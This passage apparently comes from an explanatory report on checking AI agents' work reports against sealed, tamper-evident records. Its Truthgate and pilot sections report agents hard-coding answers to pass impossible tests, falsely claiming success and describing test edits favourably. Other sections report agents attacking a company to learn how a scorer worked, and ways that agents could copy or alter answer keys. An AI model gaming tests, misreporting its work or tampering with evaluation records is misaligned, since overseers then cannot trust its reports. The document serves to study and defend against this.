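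New evidence seems to help more than reorganising old evidence. People missed as many errors with the redesigned display, which reorganised the browser agent's log, as they had before. The auditing agents found papers that the specialists hadn't considered, and accuracy rose with each stronger agent. Huang and colleagues also had agents audit one another, and swapping the two agents' roles made little difference. They conclude that the available evidence limited the results more than the auditor's skill did.

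Agents may also report differently when someone else can check their work. In the simulated telephone company, where the customer could check the state of the account, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures. They did so in 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, where only the agent could change the database. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since the customer could check in only one setting, which may have differed in other ways.

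### Small samples and planted errors

The rates in these studies are too uncertain to apply directly to a workplace. The 46% false endorsement rate for the browser agent comes from 24 verdicts with each display. Even if the verdicts were independent, the true rate for such people and tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 65%. They weren't fully independent, because each participant gave several and the experiment used only four different wrong answers. A different four might have been much easier or harder to spot. The programming result in the study of training for approval comes from ten students and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

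Accuracy also depends on what share of the claims is incorrect. Suppose a supervisor accepts 90% of correct claims and 40% of incorrect ones. If four in five claims are incorrect, as in the specialists' hidden tests, she is right 66% of the time. If only one in five is incorrect, she is right 84% of the time with the same skill. Among the claims that the researchers hadn't altered, 27% were unsupported, so the specialists' 60.8% accuracy would not hold for an ordinary report. A false endorsement rate applies more readily to other reports, but it can also change if people become less watchful when errors are rare.

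Researchers who plant errors know where they are, but can plant only the kinds they think of. A method that catches those may miss errors that arise naturally. For example, a detector that other researchers built to read a model's internal activity was almost perfect (AUROC 99.3%) at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and it did little better than guessing.

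People in experiments also know they are looking for mistakes. The specialists had money at stake, and some of the people who judged the browser agent said they wouldn't check so carefully in everyday life. This suggests that supervisors at work miss more errors than these studies found. But a supervisor at work often knows her systems well, can ask a colleague, and may have an afternoon instead of three minutes, which suggests that she misses fewer. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary reports and a reliable account of what happened in each case.

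## What makes a record sealed

A record of what happened can settle whether a report is true only if neither the report nor its readers influenced the record. Researchers therefore have to establish the facts independently of the report and store them where the agent cannot read or alter them. They also have to withhold the facts from the supervisor until she has given her verdict, set the scoring rules beforehand, and make any later change detectable.

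### Fixing the facts independently

If the manager's company asks an engineer to record why the backup failed, and he reads the agent's report first, the report can influence his record as it influenced the manager. The X-ray study has this flaw.

A record written before the agent starts can't be influenced by the agent's report, but some facts don't exist until the agent acts. If an agent reports that it searched every folder, the record has to come from a machine that logs the agent's actions as they happen. In the case Flynt describes, the agent's search scored 0.273 out of 1 against such a log, which the two approving judges never saw. A person who hasn't seen the report can also establish the facts afterwards.

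Clinical trials have a similar safeguard, called blinded outcome assessment. In a trial of a wound treatment, for example, the assessor who decides whether each wound has healed doesn't know which patients received the new treatment, because knowing might lead her to see the improvement she hopes for.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured what happens without blinding. It collected 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, mostly in the same patients. It compared the odds ratios from the two kinds of assessor. An odds ratio is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower one makes the treatment look better. The unblinded assessors' ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence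 interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients who had the new treatment, and 18% fewer among the rest.

The bias would have been hard to notice. The two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial with data on agreement, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would typically have removed the difference in the results. A record can therefore look reliable case by case and still favour one side overall.

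Other evidence conflicts with this. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't. Across 46 groups of trials with subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. But trials that blind their assessors may differ from other trials in many ways, whereas Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgments within each trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, concludes from within-trial comparisons, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits. Moustgaard and colleagues still advise researchers to use blinding.

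The bias may also depend on how much judgment the record requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible average effect in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, but a clear one in studies of subjective outcomes alone. A recorder's hopes are less likely to affect a reading of free disk space than a decision about which of several changes caused a failure. None of these trials shows how large the bias would be for someone recording facts about an agent's work, but blinding that person usually takes little effort.

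### Keeping the record from the agent

The record should be stored on a machine the agent can't reach. Otherwise the agent could copy the answer from it and give a true report without investigating, or alter it so that a false report is judged correct. Making the answer file read-only on the agent's own machine prevents alteration but not copying.

Even then, the answers can leak. Language models learn from text collected from the web, so if somebody publishes a test with its answers, models trained later may have learned the answers. An agent with a browser may also find them during the test.

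Feedback can reveal answers too. *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 400 everyday tasks over several rounds, with a simulated user commenting between rounds. A simulated user who knew the grading criteria might reveal them in its corrections, so a separate hidden judge held the criteria and private reference answers, and passed the simulated user only a coarse signal of progress. This reveals less, but an agent told it hasn't finished still learns something and can try a different answer.

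One sign of a leak is that an agent repeatedly makes true claims without having seen evidence for them. An agent that correctly blames a full disk once, without having looked at the disk or an error message, may have guessed, but if it does so in twenty tests, it probably knew the answer beforehand. Researchers can make memorised answers much less useful by randomly choosing which fault to plant in each test.

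METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Both the answers and the details of the scoring therefore need protection.

### Keeping the record from the supervisor

If the manager reads "the disk was full" before she reads the agent's report, she will reject the report. Her verdict will be right, but it won't show what she would have decided in her normal work, where she has no such note. A false endorsement rate measured this way would be close to zero even for the most misleading agent.

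The supervisor should also commit to her verdict before anybody opens the record, because people who learn the answer easily misremember having suspected it. Whoever hands her the report shouldn't know the answer either, since they might reveal it unintentionally. She can still use all her usual sources, including the job's error message if she would normally open it, because the test is meant to measure how well she judges with the evidence she really has.

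Withholding facts is acceptable in a test on a copy of the system. On the real system, someone who knew the disk was full and let the manager undo her colleague's work would be doing harm just to get a measurement. A sealed record of a real event therefore suits past cases, where the decision no longer matters.

### Setting the rules beforehand

Suppose the record lists a full disk as the cause, and the agent blamed "the 18:40 change or a storage problem". A scorer can count this answer as correct or wrong depending on whether they like the agent. If the scorer chooses the rule for such answers after seeing which agent it favours, the score partly measures the scorer's preferences.

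Fayyazi and colleagues labelled reports by agents that had taken forbidden actions. Under their final rules, a report that the agent acted and then asked for permission is candid if that is what happened, but a report that it acted "with authorization" is false if the approval came later. Before a blind check of the labels, the researchers decided that more than 80% of the "misrepresented" labels had to be right and that the labels had to catch more than 60% of the misrepresented reports. On 60 reports set aside for the check, the final rules reached 91% and 87%. An earlier version of the rules scored 85% and 96%. The researchers published both results, so readers can see what the revision changed.

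### Making changes detectable

Anyone with access to an ordinary file can edit it, perhaps without leaving a trace. Edits can be detected with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Researchers can therefore publish the hash before a test and the record afterwards, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the record has not changed.

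A hash doesn't reveal the file it came from, but somebody can guess the contents and check the guess. If the record could only read "folder name" or "disk full", an agent that saw the hash could hash both phrases and see which one matched. The researchers can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the record before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until scoring.

A signer uses a secret key to create a digital signature for a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. In a signed log, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who later deletes or rewrites an entry breaks the chain of hashes. A timestamp from an outside service shows that the file existed by a certain time.

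Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric* that ordinary agent logs often lack these protections. They usually sit in databases where an administrator can change or delete entries unnoticed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven logging tools and found that none offered a cryptographic way to detect this. The NovaFabric system adds signatures, timestamps and a log that accepts only new entries. In its author's own tests, it detected all three kinds of tampering tried.

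An unaltered log can still be incomplete. NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or tool, but on average only about 65% of the kinds of evidence each test was supposed to produce. If the person who holds NovaFabric's key signs a false record, it will pass every later check. The key therefore shouldn't belong to the agent, the supervisor or anybody who gains from a good score.

### The failed backup as a test

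With these conditions in place, researchers can turn the backup example into a test.

1. **Plant the fault.** The researchers build a copy of the company's system and toss a coin. For heads they misspell the folder name in the 18:40 change, which gives version A. For tails they make a harmless change at 18:40 and fill the disk, which gives version B.
2. **Write and lock the record.** In version B they write: "The 19:00 backup failed because the backup disk was full. The 18:40 change did not contribute." They add random characters, calculate the hash and send it to someone outside the test. They also write down the scoring rules and lock them in the same way.
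3. **Run the agent.** It works on the copy, which doesn't contain the record, while another machine logs its actions.
4. **Collect the report.** The researchers save the final text before the manager sees it. Suppose it blames the 18:40 change.
5. **Collect the verdict.** The manager reads the report, checks whatever she would normally check, and decides whether the claim about the cause is correct. The researchers save her answer.
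6. **Open the record.** The outsider confirms that its hash matches.
7. **Score both.** The scorer compares the agent's claim with the record, then compares the manager's verdict with the result.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the sealed record | The misspelled folder name | The full disk |
| Agent's claim that the change caused the failure | True | False |
| Support for the claim in the agent's log | Weak | Weak |
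| Manager's verdict | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Score for the verdict | Right | Wrong, a false endorsement |

The record separates the two columns. Each run gives only one result, so the researchers must repeat the test many times to estimate how often the manager endorses a false report.

The record needs to be worded carefully. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which tests agents that look for security flaws, warns that a vague entry makes it hard to tell whether a finding matches, while a narrow one can reject a correct finding that an agent reached by another route. "Storage problem" would be too vague here, because a missing folder is arguably a storage problem. An entry that required the agent to measure the free space would be too narrow, because an agent could also learn from the error message that the disk was full.

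The record should also contain facts rather than someone's earlier score. If an agent claims success on a task with a recorded score of zero, either the claim or the score may be wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) regrades the work before deciding whether an agent's claim of success was false.

A claim may be honest even if the record shows it to be false. *DecepEval* (2026) counts a report as deceptive only if the agent had seen the contrary evidence, and the backup agent in version B never saw the disk.

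### Truthgate

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a study of agents that write software, gives the most complete example of such a record. Its main experiments cover three models from one company on one set of short programming tasks, so its rates may not hold for other models or tasks.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on a computer. The host, the machine outside the sandbox, kept the record. It signed a log of every tool call, counted attempts to use the network, and copied the finished work after the sandbox had shut down. It then ran tests on the copy, including some the agent had never seen.

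Each impossible task came with tests that the agent could read, but either one test required a wrong answer or two tests contradicted each other. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so an agent that passed must have cheated, and nobody had to judge its intentions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180, and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. They always cheated by writing the program to treat the faulty test as a special case. Nine more cheats came from runs in which the agent knew that an AI reviewer would read its work, for a total of 55.

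After each run, Ghosh asked the model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the special case. In one, the model wrote that the program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Before being asked, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheating runs, while Haiku had mentioned it in two of three.

Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no text for the user during the work, so this doesn't mean that they lied 52 times. But a supervisor who saw only the passing tests would have accepted the work. The request also invited candour, and Ghosh warns that an agent may disclose less in a report when there is no such request or when it is writing to please its reader.

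A model judge caught all 55 cheats, both with the full record and with only the final report. A program that applied fixed rules to the host's record caught 27. It checked for particular signs, such as edited test files, and missed special cases that left no such signs. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Ghosh had predicted in writing that the rules would catch cheats the judge missed, and reported that the prediction failed.

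The judge could rely on the reports alone because they were candid, and the host's tests were needed to show which runs involved cheating. Ghosh concludes that a judge is still necessary and should read the record.

An earlier pilot shows why a record alone can't identify a false report either. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, made 36 attempts at impossible tasks. In the first 12, a label based only on the agent's actions marked nine as false claims of completion, because the agent had edited the contradictory test and then declared the task finished. But all nine reports disclosed the edit. Some still described it favorably, for example by saying the agent had "fixed a typo" in the test, and a careful scorer might call that wording leading.

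A later pilot of 40 runs with Sonnet showed the value of setting rules beforehand. Ghosh had decided to propose a larger study if at least three runs contained a false claim of success, or if any agent tampered with the record. No agent tampered, and the scoring program found two false claims, so the result under the rule was "stop". Ghosh then discovered two faults in the program. The corrected version found five false claims, all in early drafts that the agents had written before running the tests and had corrected before they finished. That count would have justified proposing the larger study, but Ghosh reported "stop" as the result and the new count as a later analysis. If the rule had not been fixed in advance, readers couldn't have told whether Ghosh corrected the program to rescue a disappointing result.

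An agent's knowledge of the record can also change what a test measures. Adding the sentence "This session is recorded." cut Sonnet's cheats from 22 to 6 on the same 60 tasks. A plain instruction not to treat tests as special cases cut the cheats to 1, so the threat of being caught may not explain the drop. Whatever the reason, results from agents that know about the record may not apply to agents that don't.

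Anyone with the evidence files can recalculate the signed verdicts, and Ghosh reports that all 1,275 from the first main study came out the same. Outsiders still have to take Ghosh's word that the signing keys stayed on the host.

### Is the record just another verdict?

Somebody has to write a sealed record, or at least decide what a machine should log, and that person can be wrong. One could object that the record is therefore only another person's verdict that is harder to tamper with.

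The manager's verdict failed because she saw the same things in both versions. The researchers who planted the fault could see the difference, so their record can differ when the facts do. They also wrote it before the report existed, so the report couldn't have influenced them. Anyone who doubts them can rebuild version B without the 18:40 change and see that the backup still fails. Similarly, the programs in Truthgate pass or fail the tests regardless of who runs them.

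The objection does apply when the author of the record knows no more than the manager. An engineer who hasn't read the report might arrive the next morning, find plenty of room on the disk, and wrongly conclude from the list of changes that the 18:40 change was to blame. His conclusion is a second verdict, and it is still wrong if he hashes and signs it.

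## Where the recorded facts come from, and when they are wrong or missing

The engineer who blamed the 18:40 change sealed his record properly, but he had no good source for what he put in it. An evaluator can plant the facts herself, run hidden tests on the finished work, log what happens, use later outcomes, or ask experts who have not seen the report. The right source depends on the claim, and any of the five can be wrong.

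### Planted facts

Planting works best for claims about causes, because an evaluator who fills the disk knows why the backup fails. She can also change the cause without changing anything the agent reads at the start, as in versions A and B.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) does this with simulated laboratories, in 52 tasks drawn from the records of real ones. An agent receives a laboratory's notebooks, data and provisional conclusions, and designs its own experiments on a limited budget. A second agent plays the laboratory. It looks up results in the real records where it can and otherwise runs programs fitted to the laboratory's data. The first agent then writes a report, and a model judge compares it with a hidden truth.

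For 11 variants of these tasks, Wan and Zhu kept the starting material word for word and changed only the true state of the laboratory. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.5 never ran an experiment that touched the changed part. In eight of the other ten, its conclusion matched the new state. An agent repeating the published answer from memory would have given the old answer.

When the record is wrong, it is usually because the planted fault isn't the only one or doesn't do what the evaluator intended. If the copy of the company's system also has an expired password, the backup will fail for a reason missing from the record. To catch such errors, the evaluator can do a trial run before any agent starts work, checking that the backup fails with the planted fault and succeeds without it. Similarly, Wan and Zhu replayed an expert's series of experiments in each changed laboratory to confirm that it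 still led to the right answer. They also asked Opus 5.5 to look for flaws in four of the simulations. It reported 39, of which 13 were real, but none of those affected the scoring.

Planting can't settle claims about real events, and most reports are about real events.

### Hidden tests

If an agent reports that it has fixed a program, the evaluator can run tests that the agent never saw. These tests show what the program does in the situations they cover, but not why it was broken.

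SWE-bench is a widely used family of coding benchmarks for AI agents. Each task comes from a real fault in a public software project, and an agent's fix counts as correct if it passes tests based on the human programmers' fix. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to remove those with unfair tests or unclear instructions, and the 500 tasks kept became SWE-bench Verified.

Many unfair tests survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one set of tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a program that solved the problem without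 it failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault, but the tests covered three because the human programmers had fixed all three at once.

OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the set's 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the set's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

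A broken test can also favour the agent. Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so a model with that score failed only about 20% of the tasks and must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests were too lax, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. In other cases, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or known it from training. When a program passes a broken test, the agent's claim to have fixed the program may still be false.

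An evaluator can catch many of these faults by trying out the tests before she seals them. Several correct programs written by different people should all pass, and programs with known bugs should fail.

### Logs

A log can settle claims about what the agent did, for instance that it searched every folder or changed nothing in a database. But it may not show whether the agent's actions were right.

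Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a simple log check on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The check compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the log showed one. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a change it should not have, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules. The log check caught all 11, but the main model judge, which read the conversation, approved them all.

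The check did much worse on the broader question of whether the agent had made the right decision about changing the database. It caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the two people found a wrong decision. When a task calls for a change, the check approves any change, even if the agent changes the wrong thing.

Comparing the final database with the state the task required caught 40 of the 53. But when Im used this method to decide whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, it wrongly passed an estimated 7.0% of all conversations and wrongly failed 11.2%. Advani's study of false claims of success used the same benchmark and the same kind of comparison, so some of the conversations it counted as failures may have gone well. The human labels are also imperfect. Im was one of the two labelers, who agreed on only 84% of the conversations before discussing their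 differences.

The remedy is to decide in advance which facts would verify the claims the agent is likely to make, and log them. For the failed backup, that means logging free disk space as well as the agent's actions.

### Later outcomes

An evaluator can use later outcomes to check forecasts, and explanations that somebody has since tested. The evaluator takes a past case, gives the agent only the evidence from before a cut-off date, and keeps what people learned afterwards as the sealed record.

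In 49 of the 52 tasks in TwinLab-Bench, the hidden truth comes from a later notebook entry, publication, correction or reanalysis. In one laboratory, for instance, a protein reading that seemed to come from the cells actually came from soap in the solution around them.

Wan and Zhu sampled 126 runs and had a language model compare each report with the hidden truth, without seeing the score. The model labelled 43 reports correct, 69 plausible but wrong, and 6 incomplete. The other 8 runs had ended without a report. These numbers are not error rates, because the sampling rule deliberately favoured failed runs. The "plausible but wrong" label covers any report whose main conclusions contradict the hidden truth somewhere, or that leaves open a main question the hidden truth settles. Nobody tested whether the 69 reports would convince a reader.

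The failures do resemble the backup agent's mistake. Wan and Zhu classified 16 failed runs by Opus 5.5 and found that the most common error, made in seven of them, was accepting an explanation without testing it against an alternative. In one task, a measurement of sugar in oysters came out about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the sample.

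Evaluators who use later outcomes risk treating the latest finding as final, but a publication can be wrong. Each entry should therefore name the publication or measurement it relies on. Evaluators should also leave out any outcome that fits several explanations, such as the manager's successful backup.

### Experts who have not seen the report

Some claims need expert judgment, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) describes First Proof, a project by 11 mathematicians who chose ten problems they had solved but not yet published. They released the problems on 5 February 2026 and set 13 February as the date for revealing their solutions. They had encrypted the solutions before releasing the problems, so no AI-written proof could have influenced them.

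But a problem can have several valid proofs, so experts can't just check whether an AI system's proof matches the sealed one. They have to read and judge it, and a persuasive proof could mislead them. Sealing works better when the answer is a number or a short fact.

Experts also make more mistakes than they expect. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote and checked. Epoch AI, which runs it, once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports a final figure of 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

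Other experts can help catch errors in an answer key by working out the answers independently before anyone uses it. Disagreement between models and the key can also point to possible errors, which someone must then check. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight sets of cybersecurity questions and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automatic checker that could search for sources examined 998 of them and found the key wrong in 238 (23.8%) and right in 653.

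The audits examined different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Answer key | What the auditors examined | Share with errors | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that a model often failed | 59.4% | Only those 138 tasks, which are 27.6% of all 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 flagged tasks | About 30% | All 731 public tasks, if the unflagged ones are sound |
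| FrontierMath | The whole set, with AI assistance | 42% | All the problems |
| Cybersecurity questions | 998 flagged questions | 23.8% | Only the 998 flagged questions |

### Correcting a record

An evaluator must be able to correct mistakes like these without changing the record just because a report is persuasive. On every question flagged in the cybersecurity audit, most models disagreed with the answer key, but the checker agreed with the key about two thirds of the time. An objection, even from many agents, is a reason to recheck the record, but it doesn't show that the record is wrong.

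The evidence for a correction has to come from outside the report. Suppose the record for version B lists a full disk, but the agent argues well that the 18:40 change was to blame. The reviewer should set the argument aside and rerun the backup on a copy of the system without the change. If the report mentions a file that nobody has examined, she can open it and use its contents as evidence.

The reviewer also shouldn't know which agent would gain. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis and the record of the model's attempt. Similarly, Im didn't tell the people labelling conversations which model had taken part or how any of the automatic methods had scored it.

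Even a blind reviewer can favour an agent if she checks only the claims that the record marks false. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true. The record wrongly marks eight true claims as false and two false claims as true, so the agent scores 74. A reviewer who checks only the 26 claims marked false will find the eight mistakes that lowered the score and miss the two that raised it. The corrected score is 82, two points too high. The audit of SWE-bench Verified has this weakness, since it covered only tasks that a model often failed. A reviewer can avoid it by checking every claim, or by also checking a random sample of the claims marked true to estimate how many mistakes raised the score.

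Every version of the record needs a date, and old versions should remain available. Epoch AI lists the date of its update and the number of problems it corrected and removed, and still provides the first version. If each version also has a published hash, nobody can pass off the corrected record as the original.

Finally, the evaluator should rescore every agent, including those that nobody complained about. Wan and Zhu changed the marking rules for a task on radiocarbon dating after 13 runs had received scores, and kept those scores. The new rules are more generous on one item, so some of the 13 runs may have scored lower than they would now. One task in 52 can't change an average much, but larger changes can alter the agents' ranking. When Berriche and colleagues scored ten models with one standard procedure, nine moved at least three places on at least one of the eight question sets.

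### Claims the record cannot decide

Sometimes a fact existed and nobody recorded it. If nothing logged the free disk space and the clean-up has since run, it may be impossible to show whether the disk was full at 19:00. The claim that the change caused the failure is still either true or false, but the evaluator should mark it unresolved, as Yang and colleagues did when the surviving evidence couldn't settle a claim. She can still judge how well the agent supported the claim, because its log shows that it never looked at the disk. Better logging would prevent the same gap next time.

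Other questions have no single answer, and better logging wouldn't provide one. In a version C of the backup example, suppose the colleague misspelled the folder name and the disk was also full. Either fault alone would have stopped the backup, so asking which one was "the" cause is misleading. The evaluator can instead ask narrower questions, such as whether the misspelling alone would have stopped the backup and whether correcting it would have been enough to make the backup run. The answer to the first is yes, and the answer to the second is no, because the disk would still have been full.

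Data analysis often raises a similar problem, because a researcher has to choose which people to include, what to measure and which other factors to adjust for. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but different prior beliefs. One of the four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The instructions described some agents as favouring immigration and others as opposing it, but all agents were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

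The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged. For example, two agents saw almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and adjusted for them. Both responses are reasonable, but the agents then explored different models and tended to report the ones that suited their beliefs. The average difference between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the difference among 42 human research teams with opposing views on immigration.

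Across the four questions, an AI review for major errors passed 137 of 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of the reports, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 (78%). The reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, without the 99 models the agent had left out, so their approval means only that the summary showed no major error. Miao and colleagues also ran the immigration question on data in which they had randomly broken any link between immigration and attitudes to welfare, so the right answer was "no relationship". The two groups still differed, though by less.

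The original question may still have an answer. Part of the disagreement could come from its vague wording, since "support for the welfare state" can mean several things. But the groups also disagreed when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance exactly which quantity to estimate. That quantity may have a true value that a better study could find, even though these data can't determine it. Until then, recording one group's conclusion as the truth would mean taking a side.

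The record can still settle narrower claims, such as what estimate a particular model gives or how many of the agent's 100 models gave estimates in the same direction. A report that gives one estimate and hides many that disagree with it is misleading, even if the estimate is calculated correctly.

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how selective such a report is with the *m*-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents carry out many plausible analyses. Among the human teams' analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had picked plausible analyses at random. A low *m*-value is a reason to ask why the researcher chose that analysis. The result can still be true, because most of the usual analyses can share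 a mistake that an unusual one avoids.

"Nobody can tell from this evidence" can also be the correct entry in a record, and it is the kind of answer some tasks in TwinLab-Bench have. The Decoder's *AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a mathematics test that includes 99 flawed problems. A model gets credit on these only if it identifies the flaw. Every model tested did so on fewer than half of them, though newer models have since replaced most of those tested. But agents shouldn't get credit for giving up too easily. The backup agent can truthfully write that it doesn't know the cause, but if the error message names the cause, it would be false to write that nobody could find out.

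### Peer prediction

Where there is no record, an evaluator could try to use peer prediction on agents' answers, which scores each answer by how it relates to the answers others give. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005 for cases such as product ratings, where no one can easily check whether a rating is honest.

Rewarding agreement alone would be a mistake, because everyone could earn full marks by always giving the same answer. One version of the method therefore subtracts the agreement between answers to unrelated questions:

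*score* = P(two agents agree on the same case) − P(they agree on two different cases).

Suppose two agents diagnose many failed backups. Every failure follows a configuration change, but these changes caused only half of the failures, and full disks caused the rest. People made half of the changes and software made the other half, and who made a change is unrelated to whether it caused a failure.

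| What both agents do | Agree on the same failure | Agree on two different failures | Score | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blame the latest change | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Read an error message that names the cause | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Blame the change if a person made it, and otherwise the disk | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

The method gives no credit to agents that always blame the latest change, which is an advantage over counting agreement. But it gives the same score to a pair of agents that find the true cause and a pair that follow the same irrelevant clue. Peer prediction theory shows that, under certain assumptions, honesty is a good strategy for an agent if the others are honest. In this example both pairs may be honest, but the pair following the irrelevant clue is wrong half the time.

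This is a serious problem for language models, which often share mistakes, as the experiments with juries of model judges showed. The cybersecurity audit also showed that many models can agree on a wrong answer. On the flagged questions, most models disagreed with the key, but the checker usually found that the key was right. Because those questions were chosen for disagreement, they don't show how often a majority of models is wrong in general.

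Peer prediction may still help an evaluator decide which claims to investigate first, particularly if the agents gathered their evidence separately. To find out how far she can trust their agreement, she would have to compare it with a sealed record of the facts on some claims.

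## Turning the record into scores

To score a report, an evaluator compares each claim with the sealed record and marks it true, false or undecided. A claim is undecided when the record neither establishes nor contradicts it. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) uses the same three marks for an agent's obligations on a task, and its rule for combining them also suits reports. One false claim makes a report incorrect, even if other claims are undecided. If no claim is false but at least one is undecided, the report is undecided.

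The percentage of claims that are true depends on how the evaluator counts undecided claims, and each way of counting them has a problem. Suppose the record shows that 70 of an agent's 100 claims are true and 10 are false, with 20 undecided. Counting the 20 as true gives 90%, but lets the agent raise its score by making claims that nobody can check. Counting them as false gives 70%, but penalizes the agent for facts that nobody logged. Leaving them out gives 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, which is accurate only if the undecided claims are true as often as the others. They may well be true less often, because facts the evaluator can't check from the record were probably hard for the agent to check too.

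Gao proposes reporting the whole range, here 70% to 90%, along with the share of cases decided, here 80%. Collecting more reports wouldn't narrow this range unless the record also improved. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* applies the same idea to existing tests of agents, using the label "Unknown" when the stored files don't show whether an agent succeeded.

The range can be wide. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* checked whether agents had done the work behind their answers. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, 25 of 97 runs failed this check and 28 had no verdict, mostly because the agent had produced nothing to check. The failure rate is therefore between 25.8%, if none of those 28 runs were failures, and 54.6%, if all of them were. Leaving them out would give 36.2%, but the true rate could still be anywhere in that range.

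Requiring a pass-or-fail verdict can also mean failing an agent because someone else didn't reply. In one of Gao's tests, the agent needed an answer from the person who had requested a document, but nobody replied. A check that looked only for the right document failed all six finished runs. The full check failed one and left five undecided, because the missing reply would have determined what the agent had to do.

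### Marks for the backup report

In the original backup report, the agent wrote "after" rather than "because", so the evaluator marks the implied cause separately from the two stated claims. *L* again measures how much more the report makes a reader believe in that cause than a neutral account would.

| What the evaluator marks | Version A (misspelled folder) | Version B (full disk) |
|---|---|---|
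| Stated: the backup failed at 19:00 | True, supported | True, supported |
| Stated: a colleague changed the configuration at 18:40 | True, supported | True, supported |
| Implied: the change caused the failure | True, weakly supported | False, weakly supported |
| Leading (*L*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Manager's verdict that the stated claims are correct | Right | Right |
| Manager's belief that the change was the cause | Right | Wrong |

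An evaluator who asks the manager only whether the report is correct will miss the case in the last row, so they should also ask her what caused the failure. If the agent had written "because", her verdict in version B would have been a false endorsement.

Without a record of the disk, we could not decide whether the implied claim and the manager's belief were true, but the other marks would stay the same.

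### One number or several

Merging these marks into one score helps a company rank the agents it is choosing between, and provides the single reward per report that training usually needs. If everyone agrees on the formula beforehand, it is also harder for a developer to advertise only its most flattering mark.

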